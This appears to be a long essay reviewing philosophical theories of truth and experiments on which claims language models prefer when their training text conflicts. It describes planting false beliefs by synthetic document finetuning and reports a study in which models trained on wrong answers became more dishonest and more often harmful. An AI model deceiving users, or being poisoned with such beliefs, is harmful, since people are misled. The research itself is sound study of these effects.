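Michael Dummett connected truth more closely to use in *Truth* (1959) and later papers. He argues that people learn what sentences mean from how others use them in circumstances they can recognise, and show their own understanding in the same way. If a sentence could be true without anyone ever being able to tell, nothing in a speaker's use of it could show that she knew what its truth would involve. Dummett concludes that truth must be connected to what would entitle people to assert a sentence, which philosophers call warranted assertibility.

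Dummett gives the example of Jones, a man who died without ever facing danger. If no evidence could ever bear on whether Jones was brave, Dummett sees no reason to insist that either "Jones was brave" or "Jones was not brave" must be true. Wright's (1984) *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* connects the problem of following rules with doubts about truth values fixed independently of any investigation.

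If Dummett is right, a model that gave each claim about Jones a probability of 0.5 would not be missing a hidden fact. But his view makes little difference to the claims about the seasons, because warrant depends on evidence, not popularity. Claim A appears in 72 documents, but the evidence in the weather reports still defeats it. Dummett ties truth to what people could in principle establish, which can still differ from what they usually write.

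### A consensus account and the cause of ulcers

Arai and Tsugawa go further than Dummett. They think Brandom's theory suits language models because models pick up inferences from examples, without explicit logical rules. They also argue that a model trained only on text has access to the world only through its training data, human ratings and conversations with users, all of which people can change. If developers replaced every "Apples are red" in the corpus with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably treat the new sentence as true.

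They conclude from this that the truth of a chatbot's claims cannot be a matter of matching the facts. They propose a consensus theory instead, in which a claim is correct if it meets the norms that people and models establish in dealing with each other. When raters mark an answer down, they penalize it much as people penalize a breach of any social norm. Arai and Tsugawa extend the account to systems in which models rate other models and no person takes part.

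This is a fair description of how ratings change what a chatbot tends to assert, but it is less convincing as an account of truth. Arai and Tsugawa say that people can easily distort the truths that reach a model this way. But if the raters accepted the claim that apples are rainbow-coloured, it would not be a distortion under a consensus theory, because it would meet the norms in force. It is a distortion only because actual apples are not rainbow-coloured. The theory also fits poorly with Brandom, who denies that the community has final authority.

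A change in expert opinion about ulcers illustrates the difficulty. In 1980, most doctors attributed stomach and duodenal ulcers to stress and excess acid, and many thought bacteria could not survive in the stomach. In 1984, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported that they had found a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in almost all the ulcer patients they examined. Ten years later, a consensus conference at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried it.

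A chatbot trained on the medical literature of 1980 and rated by doctors of that year would answer no when asked whether a bacterium causes most duodenal ulcers, and the raters would approve. A second chatbot, trained and rated in the same way in 1995, would answer yes. If consensus makes a claim true, both answers are true even though they contradict each other.

A defender of the theory could say that truth is relative to a time, but this would mean that the doctors of 1995 had not corrected those of 1980. The doctors of 1995 believed they had, because they thought they had found what had been wrong with patients all along. The defender could instead say that "ulcer" had changed its meaning, so the two answers never conflicted. That is implausible, because doctors in both years used the word for the same sores and could compare the same patients' records.

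A more promising version would identify truth with the opinion that people would reach if they investigated for long enough, an idea associated with the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. This version correctly implies that the first chatbot was wrong in 1980, even though its training text and all of its raters agreed with it. The consensus that shaped the chatbot therefore no longer decides whether its claims are true. Opinion would move towards the final consensus through biopsies and drug trials.

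Arai and Tsugawa could also restrict their theory to which chatbot answers count as acceptable at a given time. The first chatbot's answer would then have been acceptable, and a patient who relied on it would have kept taking acid-reducing drugs while the infection remained.

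## Which claim a model prefers when its training texts disagree

A chatbot trained in 1980 would have denied that a bacterium causes most duodenal ulcers, because nearly all of its training text contradicted this. A corpus evenly divided between a true claim and a false one is more revealing. If both halves were equally well written, a model that still favoured the true claim would have to be responding to something other than frequency or writing quality.

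Krestnikov created this situation with small models and mathematical problems. In the first version of his single-author preprint, he argued that models favour the truth because it compresses well, since one correct rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes. Summaries of that version are still common, but in the current version he withdraws three of its claims: that the preference grows with the space needed to describe the errors, that it appears in models of every size, and that models slightly favour errors that follow a consistent rule.

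### Two solutions to every problem

The main corpora contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors are random, so 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another they are coherent, meaning that every wrong solution to a given type of problem contains the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c instead of ab + ac. Krestnikov trained his models from scratch on these corpora, so no other training data could favour the right answers.

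A model that only matches frequencies can seem to prefer the truth when researchers compare the right answer with one wrong answer at a time, because the model splits the probability of an error among all the forms the error could take (mass splitting).

Krestnikov therefore counts all the possible errors together, in a measure called the aggregate share:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

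Frequency matching gives a share of 50% however many errors are possible, so a higher figure indicates a real preference for the right answer.

Mass splitting misled Krestnikov in his first version. He trained models on corpora with between one and ten false rules for each type of problem, and chose a rule at random for each problem. The models preferred the right answer in 47% of pairs with one false rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten. He concluded from the jump between one and two rules that models resist errors that are harder to compress. But the second rule had split the probability of the false answers without moving any to the right one. The aggregate share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two.

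The table gives his results for the main corpora, as averages over four training runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: pairs won by the right answer | Random errors: aggregate share | Coherent errors: aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

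When the errors were random, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the right answer. The figure was almost the same (59.4%) for a second corpus with a different error generator. This preference is real but much weaker than the 87.4% of pairs suggests.

The smaller models' low shares do not mean that they preferred errors, because small models are bad at arithmetic and give some probability even to wrong answers they have never seen. When Krestnikov trained models on correct solutions only, the smallest still gave 36% of the probability to wrong answers on a related test, while the largest gave them 0.3%. A small model could therefore slightly prefer the truth without this measure showing it.

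Mass splitting spoils the measurement, but it can help a user. A candidate can win an election with 40% of the vote if many rivals divide the other 60%, and a right answer can win if many different wrong answers divide the remaining probability. When Krestnikov had the largest models write out solutions by always taking the most likely next token, the one trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems and the one trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. So a model can often give right answers because its sources contain different mistakes, even if it has little or no preference for the truth.

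### Errors that follow a rule

The models showed no preference for the right answer over coherent errors at any size. The shares in the table are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. When the two solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Krestnikov found the same with ordinary prose. He took paragraphs from Wikipedia and replaced some names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true version in 46% to 49% of pairs. Each paragraph had only one altered version, so mass splitting could not affect this result. He also tried replacing names at random, but there were far too many possible false paragraphs to add up, and he draws no conclusion from that test.

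One exception was a coherent error that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. The right answer's share was 55.6% in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Perhaps the correct steps taught the model how to multiply, and the false step contradicted what it had learned from them. His other coherent rules changed every problem of a type in the same way, so they conflicted with less of what the model had learned.

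He also used this error to test the compression theory. He let the rule choose from a table of 4, 16 or 64 amounts instead of using one fixed amount. A model needs more space to store a larger table, so if models resisted errors in proportion to the space they take up, the share should have risen with table size. In the largest model, it fell from 55.6% with one amount to 51.3% with 64. Compression may still be part of the explanation for the preference against random errors, but no experiment in the paper measures it.

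### Errors that a model can learn to predict

A model can learn to predict coherent errors but not random ones. Krestnikov tested whether this difference matters in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. In one corpus, the false answer to a multiplication problem was the right answer plus one of ten fixed amounts, determined by the last digit of a number in the problem, so a model could learn the pattern. In the other corpus, the error was random. He scored the models trained on each corpus against the same set of possible errors, about 17 or 18 per problem.

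The right answer's share was 54% to 57% when the errors were random, and 43% to 45% when the model could learn which error would appear.

A share below 50% might mean that the model had come to favour the false answers, or that it had become less certain of the right answer and was spreading its probability more widely. In the 474-million-parameter model, the right answer still had about 65% of the probability when compared with only the error that the pattern picked. If the averages described a single problem, the right answer would have about 43% of the total probability, the pattern's error about 24%, and all the other errors nearly a third. So the model had not simply adopted the false pattern. It may have been uncertain about the multiplication, or it may have only half learned the pattern.

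Krestnikov cannot tell which, because he deleted the trained models and kept only the probability ratios. The two corpora also contained different problems, so one may have been harder to learn from. The experiment supports the limited conclusion that models resist errors less when the errors are predictable.

### When the errors outnumber the truth

Krestnikov used his smallest models to test what happens when a coherent error is more common than the truth. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. That figure rose to 85% when 70% of the solutions followed the false rule, and to 90% when 80% did.

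These percentages are shares of pairs, not the probabilities the models gave to each answer. Once the false rule had a majority, a model that matched frequencies perfectly would prefer the false answer in every pair, even if it gave that answer a probability of only 0.6 and the true one 0.4. The rise from 72% to 90% therefore shows how reliably a very small model detects the majority. The 28% of pairs in which the models still preferred the true answer could easily be noise, since the same models preferred each answer about equally often when the two rules were equally common.

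Random errors gave a different result. In one corpus, each problem had one correct solution and four wrong ones, so a model that matched frequencies would give the correct solution a 20% share. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 36%, or 31% when all the solutions had the same length. That average comes from only two training runs, but it is the clearest sign in the paper that a model can give the truth more weight than its frequency in the training data.

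However, each of the four wrong solutions also appeared only once, so although errors outnumbered the correct solution in total, no single error was more common than it. Of the hundred documents about the seasons, 72 make the same false claim, that the Earth is nearer the Sun in summer. The experiments with a coherent rule are a better guide to that case, and they suggest a model would prefer the false claim.

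However, they leave out an important feature of the example, which includes, besides the hundred documents, almanacs and weather reports that count against the majority's claim. In Krestnikov's main corpora, nothing outside the solutions helps a model decide between the two rules.

### Conflicting lives of invented people

Real documents that disagree usually also differ in style and source. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether these differences affect which facts models learn. They invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of facts, covering date and place of birth, university, subject of study and employer. For each person, five biographies in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. For example, Olivia Hamilton might be born in Nanjing in 2012 in a newspaper-style biography, and in Paris in 1803 in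 a novel-style one.

They trained the language model Llama 2 7B further on these biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of the conflicting facts. Each fact had exactly two versions, which appeared equally often, so a model without a preference should favor each version half the time. The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel version in 63.9% of cases, and correctly spelled biographies to badly spelled ones in 59.5%.

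The main division was between formal and informal writing. The model preferred scientific reports to novels and social media posts, but had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports (50.3%) or between social media and novels (50.2%). Preferences also varied widely by kind of fact. The model preferred the newspaper version 80.1% of the time for dates of birth but only 55.0% for employers, and good spelling made no clear difference for the subject a person had studied.

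Li and his co-authors tested whether the model chose the newspaper version only because the test statements sounded more like a newspaper. When they rewrote the statements in the style of a novel, the model still chose the newspaper version 64.8% of the time. They found similar preferences in another English model and in two Chinese ones. In a family of models of different sizes, the larger models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

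These results show that how a claim is written affects whether a model accepts it. They don't show a preference for truth, because the people do not exist. The effect could make a model more accurate in practice, since newspapers are right about dates of birth more often than novels are, but it would also favor a carefully edited hoax.

### How a source earns trust

Li and colleagues suggest that models prefer formal writing because, in ordinary training text, formal documents agree with other documents more often than informal ones do. A model that learns this pattern could give more weight to formal documents on questions where it has no other evidence.

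To test this, they invented newspapers whose names meant nothing to the model. For each person in one group, a newspaper from set A and a newspaper from set B published different biographies. Further biographies that named no newspaper supported one side or the other. For each person in a second group, the only evidence was one biography from each side. The model could therefore learn from the first group which newspapers other texts tended to support, and apply that to the second.

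When most of the extra biographies supported set A, the model came to prefer set A's claims about people whom only the two newspapers had described. It chose each side's claims about these people about equally often when the extra biographies supported both sides equally. The preference for set A also appeared when the sources differed only in whether the issue number was above or below 1,000, which is a harder cue to notice than a name.

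The researchers could also reverse the model's initial preference for newspaper-style biographies over novel-style ones. The preference disappeared when they made other text support both styles equally, and the model preferred the novel-style biographies when other text supported them nine times as often.

A further check suggests that the model learns about sources because they help it predict text. The model's activations grouped the newspapers by which side they were on when the newspaper's name came at the start of a biography, but not when it came at the end. The model reads from left to right, so a name can help it predict the facts in a biography only if the name comes before them.

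This is good evidence that a model can learn from one set of questions which sources to favor on another, as the argument about author reliability requires. But the model learned to favor sources that agreed with the majority, whether or not the majority was right. In the second group, each side had exactly one biography, so the experiment does not show whether the model would still prefer a favored source's claim if less favored sources outnumbered it. The model would have to do this to prefer the textbooks' claim over the forum posts'. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested their explanation only by training existing models further, not during the original training.

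### Believing one sentence more than another

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) studied a related effect with a stricter design in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings. Some training documents stated whom a string stood for, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and began with one of two random tags that identified the source. Other documents contained questions and answers about these people, using the same strings. The answers agreed with statements from the reliable source but not with those from the unreliable one. For example, the answers described xyz as a queen if the reliable source had identified xyz as Cleopatra, but they might place "abc" in the United Kingdom when the unreliable source had identified abc as Socrates.

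In a second stage, the researchers trained the same model on statements about new strings, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. This stage included no questions, so the tag was the only clue to which statements to believe. Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions about the people that the reliable source had identified. The effect was small but consistent over twenty training runs.

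The model learned to predict statements from both sources equally well, with essentially the same loss on each, but it used one kind more than the other when it answered questions. How well a model predicts a sentence therefore doesn't determine how much it relies on what the sentence says. This is a problem for the stronger version of the view that predictions encode only expected text, because the model used the two kinds of statement differently even though it expected them about equally.

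The researchers could not fully explain how this works. They found some evidence that the first stage changed how the model learns, so that training on a statement from the reliable source also improved its answers to related questions. The model seems to have learned more from the reliable source than from the other, but in their standard set-up they found no sign that it stored which source had made each statement. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as an inference about a source's reliability, based on how well that source's statements explain other training data.

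One result does not fit this account neatly, and the researchers could not explain it. When they asked the model directly for the name behind a string, it did even better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag.

Learning which sources are reliable can also mislead a model. In another version of the experiment, the reliable source occasionally made statements that conflicted with the answers, and the unreliable source occasionally made statements that fitted them. When the tags were right about reliability 95% of the time, the model relied more on the false statements from the reliable source than on the true statements from the unreliable one. The source's reputation outweighed the evidence about the particular person. A model that learned in this way might accept a textbook's rare mistake even when other documents contradicted it.

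Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out a greater danger with common conspiracy theories. Many documents repeat the same theory, and a model may treat their authors as reliable because the documents agree. The researchers tested only artificial data, so we don't know how strong these effects are in ordinary training.

### Facts that no document states

A model would have to combine evidence from many documents to prefer a true claim over a more popular false one without relying on the claim's source. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can do this in *Connecting the Dots*. They trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, further on documents that each gave the approximate distance between a known city and a place with a code name such as "City 50337". No document identified the place, but the distances together showed that it was Paris.

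When the researchers then asked for the city's name, the model answered correctly 56% of the time, on average over five hidden cities. It could also often answer questions that depended on knowing the city, such as which country it was in or what people eat there. The known cities in the training documents were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not get the answer just by picking a city near one of them. It answered without writing out any reasoning first.

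When the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of a model without this training, it did little better than guessing. This suggests that the trained model made the inference during training, rather than recalling a few distances and working out the answer when asked.

In another task, the training documents recorded individual tosses of a biased coin. A person would need to see at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90% confidence, whether the coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models were often wrong about the exact bias. But models trained on the 80% coin gave 80% a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did, and this difference was enough to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 models. A model can evidently combine weak evidence from many documents.

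These abilities were unreliable. Models struggled with more complicated hidden facts, and their success depended on the wording of the question. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so newer models may do better still, although the researchers could not separate the effect of size from other differences between the two. They also built each collection of documents around a few hidden facts. An ordinary corpus contains far more irrelevant text, which might make the evidence harder to combine, but its variety might help.

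### A popular error against scattered evidence

The result for City 50337 shows that a model can learn something that no document states. Nothing in the training text claimed that the city was Madrid, so the result does not show that the model would keep to its conclusion if other documents denied it.

The researchers could easily add the missing conflict by including 72 documents saying that City 50337 is Madrid and 28 saying that it is Paris, all in the same style, along with the thousands of distances. A model that only matched the frequency of the explicit claims would answer Paris 28% of the time. If it answered Paris much more often, the distances must have influenced its answers. The two cities are about 1,050 kilometres apart, and the trained model's predictions of distances to faraway cities were wrong by only 283 kilometres on average, so the evidence should be precise enough to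 distinguish them.

An additional experiment by Krestnikov comes closer to this conflict. He took problems with a coherent error and added steps that checked the answer against another kind of calculation. The checks raised the share of pairs in which the smallest models preferred the right answer from 47.2% to 70.9%. In the largest models, the share rose from 51.4% to 60.5%. This is what one would expect if models are less likely to prefer a false rule when its results have to agree with other mathematics.

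He measured only pairs in this experiment. If a wrong answer can fail a check in several ways, the probability of the false solutions may have split among them, as it did in the experiment with ten false rules. The aggregate share would show whether this happened, but he did not calculate it. He also kept the true and false solutions equally common, so the experiment could not show whether agreement with other text can overcome a majority.

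None of these experiments tests a single popular error against a rarer truth that other documents support, while keeping style and source the same. Krestnikov's coherent errors were popular, but there was no opposing evidence. Li and colleagues supplied other evidence, but it concerned the reliability of the sources. Treutlein's team scattered evidence through the corpus, but nothing contradicted it. Each of these factors has a measurable effect on its own, so a model could plausibly pass a test that combines them, but how much evidence it would take to overcome a given majority is still unknown.

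### Models that have read only old books

Another way to run the test is to train a model only on old text, because historians know many questions on which most writers of the time were wrong. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on about 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931.

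Both groups measured how much probability their models assigned to short descriptions of historical events. The models assigned lower probability to events after the end of their training text than to earlier ones. We would expect this of any model that learns about the world only from text, since a war that has not yet happened cannot have influenced what people wrote. Llama 3.1 8B, whose training text covers both periods, showed no such drop in the comparison by Luo and colleagues.

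*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested a small model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. The model imitated the period's prose style much better than a modern model did, although its writing was less coherent. Its advantage was in producing the expected text, and a writer of 1900 with mistaken opinions would have produced the same kind of text.

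The more relevant question is whether such a model can draw conclusions that the writers of its training texts missed. Levine and his co-authors repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, but they do not test this. They do report that talkie wrote a correct decoding program after being given some example programs and one that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places. The solution changed a single plus sign to a minus sign. This shows some ability to go beyond the training text, but the prompt supplied nearly everything the model needed.

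Discovering general relativity would also be much harder than preferring a minority claim, because the model would have to invent a theory that nobody had stated. Continental drift would be a fairer test for talkie, because Alfred Wegener had proposed it in 1912, and the geologists who rejected it also recorded the fossils that supported it. Researchers could estimate how often writers in the corpus accept or reject the theory, then check whether the model gives it a higher probability than those frequencies suggest.

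Researchers testing which claim a model prefers should use the base model. Levine and colleagues used Claude, a modern assistant, to rate talkie's answers during post-training, and a modern rater may reward modern opinions. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by training their assistant on answers that used almost no words beyond those in a given historical passage, though they still used a modern model to help write and select those answers.

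Dating the text correctly is a more serious problem. Old books often come with later introductions and footnotes, and some documents carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus to remove later material, yet talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Geologists came to accept that continents move in the 1960s. If talkie favoured continental drift, it might have given the fossil evidence more weight than geologists' earlier opinions, or its training data might have included a footnote from 1970.

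## What happens when new text contradicts what a model has learned

A developer could use two methods to get talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, to generate text consistent with continental drift. She could train it further on geology papers from the 1970s, which would change its parameters, or paste one of the papers into the prompt, which would affect only that conversation and leave the parameters unchanged. Both methods give the model text that contradicts what it has learned, but they can have opposite results, most clearly when the new text comes with a warning that it is false.

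Researchers usually study both routes with false claims. If a model gives the right answer before the experiment and one particular wrong answer afterwards, the new text almost certainly caused the change.

### Implanting a claim through training

The usual training method is synthetic document finetuning. A researcher describes a world in which some false claim is true, and a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents from that world. The researcher then trains an existing assistant on them as ordinary text, with the same kind of penalty as in its original training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply this method implants such claims. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts to keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated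 conversations.

One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The researchers asked the model about the temperature directly. They also had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. On most claims, the trained models did such tasks as if the claim were true. Most kept to the claim when the researchers told them that their latest training had contained something false and that they should rely on common sense. Most also kept to it through four rounds of argument with another model, which pointed out the contradictions the claim caused. A reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, was no better at rejecting the false claims when it had more time to think.

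How firmly models accepted a claim depended on how plausible it was. They readily accepted that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022, but their acceptance of an inverse cube law of gravity was brittle. The model trained on that law used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as an error when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that contained it. One explanation is that everything else the model had learned about physics still counted against the claim, much as the weather reports count against the claim that the Earth is nearer the Sun in summer.

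This experiment is better evidence of what training can do than of what it usually does, because few false claims in a real corpus are supported by 40,000 documents that all agree on the details.

### How much false text it takes

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mixtures of true and false text, varying the proportion that was false. They paired each of 52 simple facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest-running animal, with a plausible wrong answer (the tiger), and wrote both versions in several styles, from encyclopedia entries to social media posts.

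The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of this text was false, and 27% to 33% of the time when half was false. When 90% or more was false, the figure was above 55% for every model and reached about 64% for the largest. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed between about a quarter and a third, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones.

With an even mixture, that leaves roughly 40% of answers correct. This modest lead for the truth probably remains from the original training, in which correct answers were presumably far more common. Krestnikov's small models had no such earlier training, and when he trained them on an even mixture of a true rule and a consistent false one, they did not favor the true rule.

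A model's preference on a question stayed the same for a long stretch of training and then flipped suddenly. Preferences moved furthest on concrete, familiar facts and least on specialised ones, which is surprising if one expects well-learned facts to be the hardest to change. The model may start with a stronger preference for a familiar fact over the competing answer, which leaves more room for that preference to fall.

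According to the paper's summary, the false text left overall performance intact, but its results show that scores on a test of common sense fell sharply, much more than after further training without the false claims. When asked to justify the incorrect answer that helium has atomic number 4, a copy of the model saved early in training responded that helium has four protons. Copies saved later kept the false answers, but their explanations became repetitive. These later copies had so many other problems that it is hard to say the model had replaced one belief with another.

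One researcher looked for this kind of wider damage in a smaller experiment published on a forum. The researcher trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on synthetic documents supporting three false claims, then tested the effect on unrelated statements, such as that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The test used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. In the larger model, the probe scored true statements an average of 0.88 higher than false ones before the training and 0.67 to 0.78 higher afterwards, depending on the claim.

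The researcher concluded that training on falsehoods weakens a model's general ability to tell true from false. In support of this, further training on neutral dialogue left the gap at 0.88. But training on correct mathematics reduced the gap to 0.75, about as much as the false claims did, so the cause may be any large shift in the kind of text, true or false. The sets of statements were also small, with only 40 in this test.

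The forum experiment is more useful for the narrower question of whether a model that accepts a new claim also accepts what follows from it. In the smaller model, the scores of related statements generally rose along with the score of the implanted claim. In the larger one, the score for the false baking claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the scores of statements that the claim made more likely hardly changed. If a claim's meaning depends on its consequences, the larger model had learned the sentence without much of its meaning. Slocum and colleagues found broader effects with a much larger model, so this result may depend on the model, the training, or the use of a probe instead of the model's answers.

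### Training documents that warn against their own claims

A careful human reader would not believe a document that clearly warned its contents were false. In 2026, a team of researchers tested whether a model would believe synthetic documents that all carried such a warning. They used six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python.

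For each claim, the researchers generated documents that described it as true. They added several sentences to the beginning and end of each document, saying that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large recent model, on each set of documents and asked it 50 questions about the claim, including some designed to detect whether the model was only repeating it. The belief rate in the table is the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

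| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 2.5% |
| Training on documents that presented the claim as true | 92.4% |
| Training on the same documents with warnings added | 88.6% |
| Training on documents that also gave the correct facts | 39.9% |
| Training on documents whose own sentences denied the claim | 0% and 7% (two claims) |
| The documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |

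The warnings made almost no difference to what the model learned, an effect the researchers call Negation Neglect. It persisted even when they put a reminder immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim, and they found it in all four models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A smaller Qwen model also treated a claim as true more than 97% of the time after training on documents that labelled it as fiction or gave it a 3% chance of being true.

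Naming the real winner, the American sprinter Noah Lyles, helped considerably. Putting the denial in the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked best. The 7% figure comes from a claim about an invented man who, according to the documents, was not a dentist. The trained model denied that he was one when the researchers asked openly, but still tended to write "dentist" when it had to fill in a gap. When the researchers stopped the training from rewarding words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%. So the 7% mostly reflected an association between his name and the profession, which repeated denials had created.

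### Why a model can learn a warning and still accept the claim

The training penalty explains part of this. If a document consists of a warning *W* followed by a story *S*, the penalty for the whole document is

$$-\log p(W,S) = -\log p(W) - \log p(S\mid W)$$

A model can reduce the first part by learning that such documents open with a warning, and the second by learning the details of the story. But the researchers later test the model with a plain question *Q*, and the penalty does not depend on *p(S | Q)*, the probability of the story after that question. Two networks could therefore predict the documents, including the warnings, equally well, even if one assigns a high probability to Sheeran's victory only after a warning and the other does so whenever his name appears with the Olympics.

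When the denial is instead inside the sentence, the words after "Ed Sheeran" are "did not win", so a model that learns to continue the sentence learns to deny the claim. It needs no separate rule about when to use the denial.

An additional experiment confirms the possibility of the first kind of network, which rejects the claim but still predicts the documents well. The researchers trained a model on documents with warnings about a false eruption of Vesuvius in 2015, together with 150 questions whose answers did not endorse the claim. The model learned to reject the claim, and its loss on new documents of the same kind was 1.12, the same as for a model trained without the answers. But when the researchers removed the answers and continued training on the documents alone, the belief rate climbed quickly, even though rejecting the claim had not made the model's predictions less accurate.

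Why it does so is unclear. Perhaps strengthening an association everywhere takes a smaller change to the parameters than strengthening it only after a warning. If so, a model that doesn't need to store the false claim might not come to accept it. In a short unpublished check, the researchers put a description of the claim in front of each document and did not train the model to predict that description. The model could then copy the claim from the description instead of storing it, and it did not come to accept the claim.

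These results are a problem for the argument that models come to track truth by sorting reliable text from unreliable text. A document that repeatedly says its own content is false is about as clear a case of unreliable text as possible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a tag can affect how much a model learns from a statement, but only after the model has seen many examples of what the tag implies. Ordinary text contains few documents that present a story in detail and also say it is false, so a model may never have had a reason to learn what such a warning implies. Negation Neglect reports mixed to negative results from a small-scale attempt to teach this.

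Models also identify Harry Potter as fictional, although they were trained repeatedly on text that presents the books' contents as fact. The effect therefore can't be as strong in original training as it is in these experiments, or models would constantly confuse fact with fiction. But original training also includes many documents that describe Harry Potter, within their sentences, as a character in a series of books. One of the researchers recalls an unpublished run in which half of the documents supported the claim and the other half denied it within the sentence. The model almost completely rejected the more outlandish claims. If that result holds up, it would suggest that what a model learned earlier can determine which claim it accepts when new documents conflict, even though it gives little protection when they all agree.

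### Repeating a false claim without accepting it

Training can also change what a model writes while preserving much of its earlier preference for true answers. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The answers it then wrote to new questions in its own words were about as wrong as those it was trained on. But when given a choice of answers, it still assigned the highest probability to the true one. The written answers alone would have suggested that the model had lost the knowledge.

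They then compared two ways of training models to assert a single false version of a recent news event. For one set of training answers, they instructed a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave it a coherent account of a world where the false version was true, including what had happened as a result. They then trained models on the answers alone, without these instructions. Models trained on either set asserted the false version. However, a probe indicated that models trained on answers based on the coherent account usually rated the false version above the true one, while those trained on the other set retained more of the original fact.

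This supports one part of the argument that truth involves fitting with other claims. A falsehood seems to displace a fact more thoroughly when it comes with consequences and explanations, so a well-constructed hoax should damage a model's knowledge more than a false claim stated on its own.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues focused on a side effect of this training. The more strongly the model still represented the true answer afterward, the more often it gave harmful replies to unrelated questions. In mathematics, the share of harmful replies rose from 4% after training on slightly wrong answers to over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. The researchers suggest that training a model to give answers that conflict with what it represents as true makes it more dishonest in general. The correlation was also strong across the news events, with the exception of a claim about Pluto, but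 a correlation does not establish that this conflict causes the harmful replies.

### A false sentence in the prompt

To study the other route, researchers put a false statement in the prompt and then ask about the same fact. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example "The capital of France is London." A model that answers "Paris" has used its stored knowledge, and one that answers "London" has followed the prompt. In a variant, the prompt contains two or more passages that contradict each other.

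Early results seemed to conflict. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in real passages with wrong ones and found that models still gave the answer they had learned about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models adopted it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), who reviews both studies in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. When "London" replaces "Paris" in a passage about Paris, the passage still mentions the Seine and the Eiffel Tower, so much of it supports the original answer.

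He did not test this explanation, but *Memory vs. Context?* provides some support for it. The study tested 31 openly available models, from GPT-2 (2019) to recent Qwen3 and Ministral models, on false statements about capitals, authors, sports and other subjects. Every model followed the prompt more often when it contained a coherent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on the false statement instead of a single false sentence. The typical increase was 19 percentage points.

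The extra length might be responsible in Pythia, a family of models from 2023. When the researchers put a passage about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, the 2.8-billion-parameter model followed the prompt 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same passage had no consistent effect on the newer models, and some of them went back to the stored answer. For the newer models, coherence is a better explanation than length, although repetition could also play a role, since a passage that elaborates on a claim also repeats it.

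Repetition also had a strong effect on the Pythia models. When the false capital was stated twice instead of once, all of them chose it 85% to 97% of the time, and further copies added little. Repeating a claim adds no new evidence for it, but after two statements that the capital of Poland is London, "London" is a very likely next word.

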